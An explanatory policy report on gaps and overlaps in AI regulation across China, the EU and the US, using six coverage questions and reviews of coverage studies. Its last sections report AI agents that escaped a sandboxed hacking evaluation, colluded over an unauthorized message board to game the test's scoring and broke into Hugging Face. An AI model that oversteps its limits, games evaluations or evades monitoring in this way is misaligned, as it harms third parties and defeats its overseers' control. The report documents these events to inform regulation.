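# Gaps between layered AI regulations in China, the European Union and the United States

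## How AI rules are divided, and what it takes to cover a risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of rules governments use to control how companies and public bodies build, sell and use AI systems. China, the European Union and the United States each spread these rules across several instruments. An instrument here means any single law, regulation, standard, official guideline or formal commitment that governs AI. One chatbot may come under separate laws on the computing power behind it, privacy, the labelling of its output and how it treats children, each with its own scope, start date and enforcer. Several instruments can apply to the same chatbot without any of them covering a particular harm. This section explains how such gaps arise and what legislators can do about them.

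### Capability, data, labels and conduct

Most AI rules govern one of four things.

Capability rules depend on how powerful a model is, or on a proxy such as the amount of computation used to train it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the largest developers of such models must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which are roughly the risks of a single incident that kills or injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The EU's capability rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and add duties for the most advanced ones.

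Data rules govern the information that goes into a system and the records a company holds about people. Many predate chatbots. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not mention language models, but it binds AI developers because training data usually contains personal data.

Label rules require a mark on AI output, or a notice to users that they are dealing with a machine. Conduct rules govern what people and companies do with AI. One of the newest is California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The act bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

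The table below has one instrument of each kind from each jurisdiction. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's lead regulator of online and AI services, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is its industry ministry. The AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The dates for the Chinese AI measures come from Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), and those for the EU's AI Act come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) covers California's labelling law, whose start date the legislature moved from January to August 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2025).

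| What the rule governs | China | European Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | AI Ethics Review Measures (trial); March 2026; MIIT and other ministries | AI Act, rules on general-purpose models; 2 August 2025; AI Office | California SB 53; 1 January 2026; state Attorney General |
| Data | Personal Information Protection Law; 1 November 2021; CAC | GDPR; 25 May 2018; national data protection authorities | California Consumer Privacy Act; 1 January 2020; state privacy agency and Attorney General |
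| Labels | AI Labelling Measures; 1 September 2025; CAC | AI Act, Article 50; 2 August 2026; AI Office and national authorities | California AI Transparency Act; 2 August 2026; Attorney General and other state authorities |
| Conduct | Interim measures on AI companion services; 15 July 2026; CAC and four other bodies | AI Act, prohibited practices; 2 February 2025; AI Office and national authorities | California companion chatbot law (SB 243); 1 January 2026; lawsuits by injured users |

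The table groups rules by main purpose, but the fit is rough. The AI Act fills three of the four European cells. China's companion measures are mainly conduct rules, but they also impose duties on training data and labelling. China's capability entry fits least well, because an outside expert review under the ethics measures depends on what a system does and where it is used, rather than on a count of training operations. The triggers that Legal 500 lists are systems that can influence human behaviour, models with a large effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings.

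### How each jurisdiction builds its rules

Chinese regulators write a new measure when a new technology begins to worry them, which Legal 500 calls a "small-incision" approach. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, rules on "deep synthesis" (the Chinese regulatory term for deepfakes and other synthetic media) on 10 January 2023, and rules on public generative AI services on 15 August 2023. Rules on labelling, ethics review and companion services came later, and a draft on digital virtual humans is out for consultation. Three general statutes, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, underlie these measures. The National People's Congress put an AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared.

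The first two of these measures had specific origins. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) traces the rules on recommendation algorithms to Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm weakened the Communist Party's control over which stories readers saw. Regulators added provisions on scheduling workers after a 2020 magazine article described the dangers that routing software created for delivery riders. The words "artificial intelligence" appear nowhere in these rules. The deep synthesis rules go back to viral face-swap videos. Measures written this way closely fit the problems that prompted them, but a new problem tends to need a new measure.

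Enforcement in China is also split among agencies. The CAC leads, MIIT handles industry and standards, the market regulator handles consumer protection and competition, and the Ministry of Public Security handles fraud and other crime. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those with missing filings or labels.

The EU's AI Act is a single, horizontal law, meaning it applies across sectors and technologies. It bans a short list of practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems (those in sensitive uses such as hiring, and those inside regulated products such as machinery), requires transparency in certain situations, and has a separate part for general-purpose models. It divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses a system in its work. The Act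 entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk stages to December 2027 and August 2028.

The AI Act applies alongside the GDPR, the Digital Services Act for online platforms, the Cyber Resilience Act for digital products and several other laws, each with its own authorities. Enforcement of the AI Act itself is also divided. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office enforces the transparency rules and the bans where one company supplies both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it, and for systems inside the largest platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, and national authorities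 cover the rest.

The US Congress has passed no general AI statute. Federal agencies apply existing sector laws; the Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews AI in medical devices. Courts apply general law such as negligence and consumer protection, and states, especially California, write new AI laws. This is why every US entry in the table is from California. New York and Illinois have laws much like SB 53, but they don't take effect until 1 January 2027.

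CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate the most advanced models. An executive order of December 2025 called for a national framework to replace state laws it considered onerous. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. California's legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August 2026, the last day of their session. WilmerHale notes that while Newsom was deciding which to sign, AI executives met President Trump in Washington to endorse industry self-regulation.

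### Gaps, overlaps, seams and owned risks

With rules in this many pieces, four terms help to describe how well the pieces fit.

An overlap exists when two or more instruments place similar duties on the same party for the same risk. Firms notice overlaps quickly because they pay to comply with each instrument. In the EU, for example, the AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems, and the GDPR often requires a data protection impact assessment for the same system. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, counts this as duplication because the two assessments differ in scope, procedure and supervisor. IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a chart comparing the two laws, shows similar pairs of duties for record-keeping,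 security and human oversight.

A seam is the line where one instrument's coverage ends and another's begins. For example, China's companion measures apply to services that offer ongoing emotional interaction and expressly exclude work assistants and customer service bots, which stay under the general rules for generative AI. The boundary between a companion and a work assistant is therefore a seam. A seam is not a problem in itself, as long as the other side is also covered.

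A risk is owned when at least one binding instrument makes a party that can reduce it responsible for doing so, and an authority can enforce that duty. Non-consensual sexual deepfakes only recently became an owned risk under the AI Act. Eight of the nine prohibitions that the European Commission now lists took effect in February 2025. The ninth, which bans AI systems that generate these deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The AI Office or a national authority can now act against the company behind such a system.

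A gap is a risk for which no single instrument satisfies all six of the coverage questions below. The same set of laws often has both gaps and overlaps. Some gaps are accidents of drafting, while others are deliberate, as when legislators want to exempt researchers or small firms.

### Six coverage questions

To find out whether an instrument covers a risk, one can ask six things about it:

1. System: does it reach this AI system or model?
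2. Harm: does it reach this harm?
3. Party: does it place the duty on the party in control of the risk?
4. Place: does it apply in this place?
5. Date: is it binding now?
6. Enforcement: can someone enforce it?

Each later section on a kind of gap takes one of these questions and looks at cases where the answer is no.

Whether an instrument covers a system depends mostly on definitions and thresholds. When California's AI Transparency Act became operative in August 2026, it applied to image, video and audio generators with more than one million monthly visitors or users, so it did not cover smaller tools that can make the same fake photographs. Whether an instrument covers a harm is a separate question, because it may apply to a system without addressing the harm at issue. For example, a chatbot may explain how to make a nerve agent without using anybody's personal data. Data protection law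 would not address that harm, even if it binds the chatbot's developer in other respects.

A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can decide when to use it and when to overrule it, but cannot retrain the model. If a rule makes the hospital alone answerable for the model's errors, the responsible party can do only part of what is necessary. Place matters too, and covers both where the user is and where the company is. SB 53, for instance, applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in California.

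The last two questions need separate answers, as the EU's rules on general-purpose models show. Those rules have bound model providers since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, so for a year the AI Office could not punish a breach. From that day, Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports, the AI Office could request documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

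Suppose that a Chinese company runs a virtual-partner app and that a lonely adult in Chengdu comes to depend on it. China's companion measures apply to the app because it simulates a personality and keeps up an emotional relationship. They address the harm because they forbid providers to induce emotional dependency. The duty falls on the provider, who designs the app, though app stores must also check that the provider has filed a safety assessment. The user is a member of the public in China, and the measures took effect on 15 July 2026. Five authorities, including the CAC, can enforce them with powers that range from a warning to an order to stop the service, and with fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). The measures meet all six conditions, so the risk is covered.

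A risk counts as covered if somebody has an enforceable duty to deal with it. The penalty may still be too small to change a large company's behavior, as with a $30,000 fine.

If the company were outside China, the companion measures would probably not apply to it. They cover services for the public within China but do not mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins think it unlikely that they extend offshore. The 2023 rules on generative AI do expressly apply to foreign providers, but they are mainly about unlawful content, training data and complaints. The authorities wrote the companion measures because earlier rules did not fully address emotional dependency. Someone who accepted a yes under either instrument would therefore answer yes to all six questions, even though the user in Chengdu would have little protection.

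Rules that each meet only some of the conditions for covering a risk do not cover it together, because an authority enforces one duty at a time. To act against a provider, the CAC has to identify a duty in force that the provider owes for the service and harm in question. It cannot combine the list of harms in one measure with the list of responsible parties in another.

The first of two complications is that instruments often refer to each other. The companion measures apply the penalties in the data and cybersecurity statutes where those exist, and supply their own where they do not. China's generative AI rules bring in duties from the same statutes. It is sensible to count the borrowed text as part of the instrument that borrows it, but only if legislators made the link, not the analyst.

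General law is the other complication. An instrument can pass all six questions without a word about AI in it. In a Chinese case about a companion app that used a real person's name and likeness without permission, the Beijing Internet Court found an infringement of personality rights, which are ordinary civil rights that long predate such apps. Any claim that a risk is a gap therefore has to survive a check against general law as well as AI law. (General law usually acts after the harm, through a lawsuit that the victim has to bring, so a yes on enforcement may be worth less there.)

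### Why four instruments can do the work of one

Some arithmetic shows how much difference the all-six requirement makes. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how well any real law performs.

Suppose an instrument passes each of the six questions for 80% of risks, and the six results are independent. It would then cover only about 26% of risks, because covering a risk requires passing all six questions (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26).

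If four such instruments succeed and fail independently of one another, the chance that all four miss a risk is (1 − 0.26)^4, or about 0.30, so the chance that at least one covers it is about 0.70. A checklist that pools partial passes from different instruments would wrongly put the chance of coverage at about 0.99. The chance that at least one of the four passes a given question is 1 − 0.2^4, or 0.9984, and the chance that this holds for all six questions is 0.9984^6, or about 0.99.

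The 0.70 depends heavily on the instruments being independent. If all four contain the same exemptions, they cover only what one does, and the chance of coverage is 0.26. Real sets of instruments presumably fall somewhere in between. If they have two of the six answers in common (perhaps the same size threshold and the same exclusion for some harm) and the other four are independent, the chance of coverage with four instruments is 0.8^2 × [1 − (1 − 0.8^4)^4], about 0.56. Adding more instruments can never raise it above 0.8^2, or 0.64.

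| Number of instruments | Independent | Two answers in common | Same exemptions throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

On the same assumptions, a single instrument that passed each question with probability 0.95 would cover about 0.74 of risks (0.95^6), slightly more than four independent instruments that passed each question with probability 0.8. Fixing the exemptions in one law can therefore cover more risks than passing three new laws.

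Shared exemptions are common because drafters copy from each other and worry about the same objections. China's generative AI rules and its companion measures both apply to services for the public, so a system that a company keeps for its own staff probably falls outside both. The American laws on frontier models, the industry's term for the most powerful ones, are even more alike. Illinois legislators based their act on California's and New York's, and New York's governor negotiated changes that brought her state's act into line with many of California's provisions. According to KPMG, all three use the same threshold of 10^26 training operations to define a frontier model and the same $500 million in annual revenue to define a large developer. New York and Illinois will add fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with California's $1 million, and Illinois will require a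 yearly outside audit from 2028. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside all three laws, so these additions won't apply to it.

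## Why divided rules leave gaps, and what coverage studies have found

### Problems that no regulator has to claim

Laws with the same exemptions leave the same risks uncovered, but that doesn't explain why no regulator acts to cover them. In 2003 the American legal scholar William Buzbee proposed an explanation he called the "regulatory commons".

In the classic tragedy of the commons, herders overgraze a shared pasture because each one keeps the whole profit from an extra cow and bears only a fraction of the damage. In Buzbee's version, regulators who share a problem do too little about it. A regulator who takes on the problem spends money, uses up political capital, has no control over the other regulators, and may see the new rule fail because of something the others do. A regulator who leaves it alone is fairly safe, because the public can't easily tell which regulator to blame.

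In a toy example (not Buzbee's), solving a problem brings 100 points of political credit and takes effort worth 30 points from the regulator who solves it. A regulator with sole charge of the problem will act. If several regulators share the field, and the public divides the credit equally among them whoever does the work, each of three regulators would still gain by acting (33 points against 30). With four regulators, none would gain (25 against 30), although the problem is as serious as before.

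The theory predicts neglect of harms that are spread thinly over many people and many regulators' jurisdictions, not neglect of AI as a whole. Many politicians want credit for acting on deepfakes or on chatbots that befriend children, where the victims and the companies responsible are easy to identify.

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, studied the related problem of agencies that have the power to act but share it. The US Congress often gives several agencies the same job, or divides a larger one among them. Fifteen federal agencies have a role in food safety, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell. President Obama's favorite example was salmon, which the Interior Department oversees in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water.

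Freeman and Rossi accept that shared authority among agencies can produce gaps and duplication, but think poor coordination is the bigger problem, because agencies work at cross purposes or fail to use each other's expertise. Critics blamed poor coordination for the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks and for the response to Hurricane Katrina. Freeman and Rossi argue that merging agencies would not solve the problem. Shared authority is a persistent feature of the American political system, and it also has benefits, since specialized agencies know their fields and can check one another.

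Buzbee's kind of gap is fairly easy to find because there is no rule. Gaps caused by poor coordination are harder to see, and the six coverage questions can miss them. If some authority can enforce the duty, the answer to the last question is yes, even if every authority is waiting for another to act first. The EU may be vulnerable to such gaps. Graux and colleagues found that the AI Office's role overlaps with those of data protection authorities and market surveillance bodies, and warned of fragmentation where several authorities hold powers without firm arrangements for coordinating them.

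### Old scandals and old definitions

Gaps also arise because lawmakers tend to regulate the most recent problem, as China did with its measures on recommendation algorithms and face-swap videos, and because they describe the technology as it exists when they write the rules.

For that second reason, the EU's AI Act nearly became law without specific rules on general-purpose models, which underlie most of today's AI products. The European Commission published its proposal in April 2021. According to Graux and colleagues, it contained no rules on general-purpose models and did not mention them by name. It sorted AI systems by what people use them for, so a model with no fixed use fitted into none of its risk categories. General-purpose models became popular while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating, so the negotiators had time to add a separate set of rules for them before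 the Act's adoption in June 2024.

Drafters can avoid this with a broad definition, but a broad definition may cover too much. The Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy", and Graux and colleagues point out that it may include conventional software.

Regulators' mandates can also be older than the technology they cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models. Four in five of the bodies that govern AI there received their mandates before general-purpose AI became a regulatory concern. The duties they enforce mostly fall on firms they already supervised, which use models but don't build them. Bans on what a person does with a system are almost four times as common as bans on what a system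 can do, so enforcement usually has to wait until someone misuses the system.

New law is slow to arrive even when nobody much objects to it. One US provision, on research fellowships in a flood-forecasting law, took 664 days from proposal to enactment. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, compare this kind of delay with the fewer than 100 days between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. (The comparison is a little unfair to Congress, because a new version number does not always bring a new kind of risk.)

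### A count of a thousand documents

If these explanations are right, AI rules should cover familiar harms more heavily than diffuse or new ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have made the largest attempt to check this.

The pilot study, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), classified more than 950 documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar texts. An update that CSET announced in April 2026 took the total past 1,000. To choose a language model as the classifier, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and settled on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored every document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 risks. A 1 means the risk is absent, a 2 means a brief mention with no specific measures, and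 a 3, or "good coverage", means measures with clear procedures, usually taking up at least a paragraph.

Six documents is a small sample for this kind of test, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the risks that appear in the most documents are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. AI welfare and rights appear in the fewest, followed by multi-agent risks (those that arise when AI systems interact with one another), the devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm. The initiative's *AI Governance Map* cautions against concluding that governance failure is among the most covered risks, because the language model did not interpret that term accurately enough.

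Hung and colleagues used the same ratings to look more closely at 684 enacted and proposed US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The table below gives some of their counts.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Good coverage as a share of mentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26% |
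| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 | 39% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Devaluation of human work and culture | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 | n/a |

Each of the 24 risks gets good coverage in fewer than half of the documents that mention it. Nearly half of all the documents mention security weaknesses, but usually in a few sentences. Nine documents mention multi-agent risks, and only one of those sets out measures in any detail.

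Hung and colleagues observe that coverage tends to be thin where harms are complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible for them, roughly as Buzbee's theory predicts. Another possible explanation is that some risks are new. This is probably a good explanation for multi-agent risks, which legislators have had little time to consider. It is less convincing for environmental harm, which has long concerned governments, though ordinary environmental law may already apply to data centers and reduce the need for AI-specific rules.

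### From a mention to a duty

These counts are weak evidence of gaps in the sense used here, partly because AGORA's documents are mostly American and most are federal proposals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that only 43% of the documents it classed as "hard law" had become law, while 46% were defunct. A defunct bill with a careful section on multi-agent risks would raise the count even though it has no legal force.

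The classifier's errors also tend to overstate coverage, because it sometimes counted a document as covering a risk when the text only contained language about governance.

The choice of documents has the opposite effect, because AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it. In finance, for example, a survey of 272 experts gave the finance and insurance sector a median rating of "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 of the 684 federal documents mention the sector. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that finance is heavily regulated in general. Banking law may cover many of the risks that seem to be missing, but finding out which would require checking each risk against that law.

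Two other studies looked at legal force. Schwab and colleagues recorded provisions in four areas: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation of models, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires companies to evaluate the models they develop. Someone who only counted topics would think most of these countries were well covered. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) attributes this kind of false sense of safety to loose use of the term "AI regulation".

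Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies against 29 risks, giving 3 points to provisions that come with enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and only 2% of the 609 scores were 3s, nearly all of them for the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. The scores are one researcher's judgments, although the reasoning behind each is public.

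The average is also a poor measure of gaps. One enforceable instrument is enough to cover a risk, even if a diplomatic declaration scores zero on it. A risk on which every instrument scores badly is a better sign of a gap, and Franklin found eleven that scored near zero on all of them. However, some of the eleven are names for remedies, such as "autonomous escalation protocols" and "macroprudential AI regulation", so a law that tackled the underlying harm in another way might score zero.

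### The objection that there are too many rules

Many European lawyers and companies complain instead that the rules overlap. Graux and colleagues compare the AI Act with nine other parts of EU digital law and label each point of friction an overlap, a gap or an inconsistency. They use "inconsistency" for duties on a company that fit badly together, and "gap" for a question the law doesn't clearly answer, such as how rights over personal data apply once the data is inside a trained model.

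Overlaps between rules get most of the attention. An essential service that uses AI may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2. A very large online platform may have to do one risk assessment under the AI Act and another under the Digital Services Act. Graux and colleagues consider many of these duties reasonable on their own, but think the combination delays products and hurts small European firms more than multinationals, which can better afford the compliance work.

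This emphasis partly reflects the assignment, because the Parliament's industry committee asked the researchers how overlaps and inconsistencies hold back European industry, not to look for harms that no law covers. As evidence that the EU lags, they note that three companies on Forbes's 2025 list of 50 leading AI firms were from the EU and 42 were American, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Parliament Publishes Report on Interaction Between EU Digital Regulations*. The AI Act can't have caused much of that difference, since most of its duties did not yet apply.

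The complaint is more persuasive where duplication makes people less safe. heise online's *AI regulation* summarizes a study for the Bertelsmann Foundation by the law professor Philipp Hacker, who describes the Act as "insufficiently coordinated" with other laws. He warns that contradictory rules in healthcare could delay tools such as cancer detection software, at a time when the bodies that approve them are already short of capacity.

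Even if all of this is right, it doesn't show that gaps are rare, because overlaps and gaps usually affect different parties or different risks. A hospital may file two assessments for one diagnostic system while no authority has a duty to consider how that system interacts with an insurer's AI agent. Removing one of the assessments would save the hospital money but leave the risk from that interaction unchanged.

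Efforts to avoid overlap may create gaps. Hung and colleagues suggest that some federal documents are thin because their drafters did not want to duplicate existing rules. That is sensible if the existing rule covers the risk, but if it doesn't, each set of officials can claim that the other's rule does. Similarly, before legislators simplify the law by deleting one of two overlapping duties, they need to know that the other passes all six questions by itself.

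### Gaps that lawmakers choose

Lawmakers left some gaps on purpose. The AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and it has lighter rules for some open-source models and for general-purpose models that do not pose "systemic risk". It places no duties on AI systems it treats as minimal-risk. Hung and colleagues think many US federal documents may be brief because of a deliberate preference for flexibility.

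Lawmakers have good reasons to exempt small firms and keep rules general. Compliance costs weigh most on small firms, and a very specific rule can force everyone to adopt the wrong safeguard. But vague rules leave loopholes, and exemptions for small firms also protect careless ones.

Intentional gaps are usually visible in the text, as an exemption clause or a size limit. An unintentional gap can arise without any such clause, as when the 2021 proposal left out general-purpose models. An intentional gap may also no longer serve its purpose. Legislators often exempt small developers on the assumption that they build less dangerous systems, but that becomes less true as the cost of building a capable model falls.

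The AI Act also offers a compromise, the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new system under a regulator's supervision. The regulator will not fine the company for breaking the Act during the test if the company keeps to the agreed plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith.

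## Systems that are never offered to the public

AI companies do most of their testing without a regulator's supervision, and their staff often use a model long before anyone outside the company can. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model within the company, before or without public release. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect that internally deployed models will usually be more capable than publicly available ones, and that developers may run them with fewer safeguards. But much of AI law starts to apply only at release.

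### China's exemption and its ethics reviews

Article 2 of China's 2023 generative AI measures exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The CAC's April 2023 draft had no such exemption. The exemption applies however powerful the model is, so it covers a laboratory testing a model's hacking skills as well as an office using one to summarize meeting minutes.

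China's 2026 ethics review measures cover AI research and development that may create ethical risks, for instance to health, human dignity or public order, even if it never leads to a public service. The university or company doing the work must submit such a project to an ethics committee, which considers, among other things, whether people can keep the system under control.

This brings in some of the research that Article 2 leaves out, but it is a poor fit for a test of hacking ability. The closest trigger for a further review by outside experts is high autonomy in safety-critical settings, which does not clearly describe a model attacking practice targets on a company's own computers. The developer's own committee would therefore probably be the only reviewer. Because it would do most of its work before the project began, it might prevent an accident but would do little to help warn the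 victims of one.

### The EU's market test

The AI Act's exemption for systems built solely for scientific research, in Article 2(6), is of limited use to commercial laboratories. Article 2(8) matters more to them because it excludes research, testing and development on any AI system or model until the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, although other EU law still applies. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3 defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An agent's escape from a laboratory does not meet that definition, so this limit on the exclusion does not apply to it.

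Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as supplying a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market for the first time. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for its first use in the EU, including the provider's own use. A company in Lyon that builds a hiring system purely for its own personnel department has therefore put it into service. Article 3(11) covers only systems, so only Article 3(9) applies to a general-purpose model by itself.

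Under Recital 97 of the Act, a provider's duties for a general-purpose model should not apply when it uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties do apply to some internal use. An example might be a developer that relies on an unreleased model to write the code of a product it sells, though the word "essential" leaves much open to argument. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU laws but are not binding.

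Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties under Article 55, including assessing risks that stem from a model's development. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary framework from July 2025 that OpenAI has signed, extends this assessment to the model's whole life, including development before release. Its security measures cover escape or sabotage by the model, and signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Unlike California, the Code does not require a regular report devoted to internal use.

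All of this applies only to models that the provider places on the EU market at some point. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines blur that boundary slightly. Under them, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, and anything the same provider later develops from that run counts as the same model. A research prototype might therefore come under the duties that apply to a product on sale if both came from the same run, but not if the prototype had its own.

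### What California asks about internal use

California's SB 53 has the most direct duty of the three. It requires a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer picks and reports to the office (Business and Professions Code section 22757.12(d)). Cal OES runs a confidential channel for them, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

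The developer must also explain in its published safety framework how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law requires the developer to follow this framework.

Because the duty is to summarize "any" assessment, a developer that makes none has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a risk assessment triggers a reporting duty but doesn't have to meet a minimum standard, companies have a reason to assess less, or less rigorously. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring companies to make the assessments they promise in their frameworks, but each company decides what to promise.

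Several of the law's other duties depend on deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party. For example, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, so a model used only inside the company needs no report. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased models from theft or tampering, but this does much less to protect people outside the company from harm caused by those models.

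California's SB 53 also requires incident reports, which can cover unreleased models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, from bodily injury up to the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage of a catastrophe. The fourth requires no harm. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

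New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act now define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. Once New York's law takes effect, developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a different list of incidents, which included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Bringing the act into line with California's removed that category.

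### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks turned off. It ran the models in an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The models, working as agents, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, though nobody had instructed them to.

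*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the findings of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it.

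According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and that OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

According to OpenAI's report, most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that requires safety checks before release would not have applied to the prototype.

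There had also been warnings. Agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. It took the service offline and made repairs. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

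### Who had to prevent it, report it or investigate it

The table shows what the main instruments would have required of a developer in each jurisdiction in July 2026 if each had run the same test with the same result.

| Instrument | Prevention | Notice | Inquiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's generative AI measures | None, because there is no public service | None | None |
| China's ethics review measures | Committee review before the project starts | No clear duty to warn the victim | Mainly the committee's own follow-up |
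| EU AI Act | Only if the model counts as placed on the EU market | Same condition | Same condition; AI Office enforcement powers began on 2 August |
| California SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | None, according to the state emergency office | No special investigating body |
| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| California's general business and nuisance law | Court orders, after a lawsuit | None | Subpoenas |

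Only a California official has said whether the real case had to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

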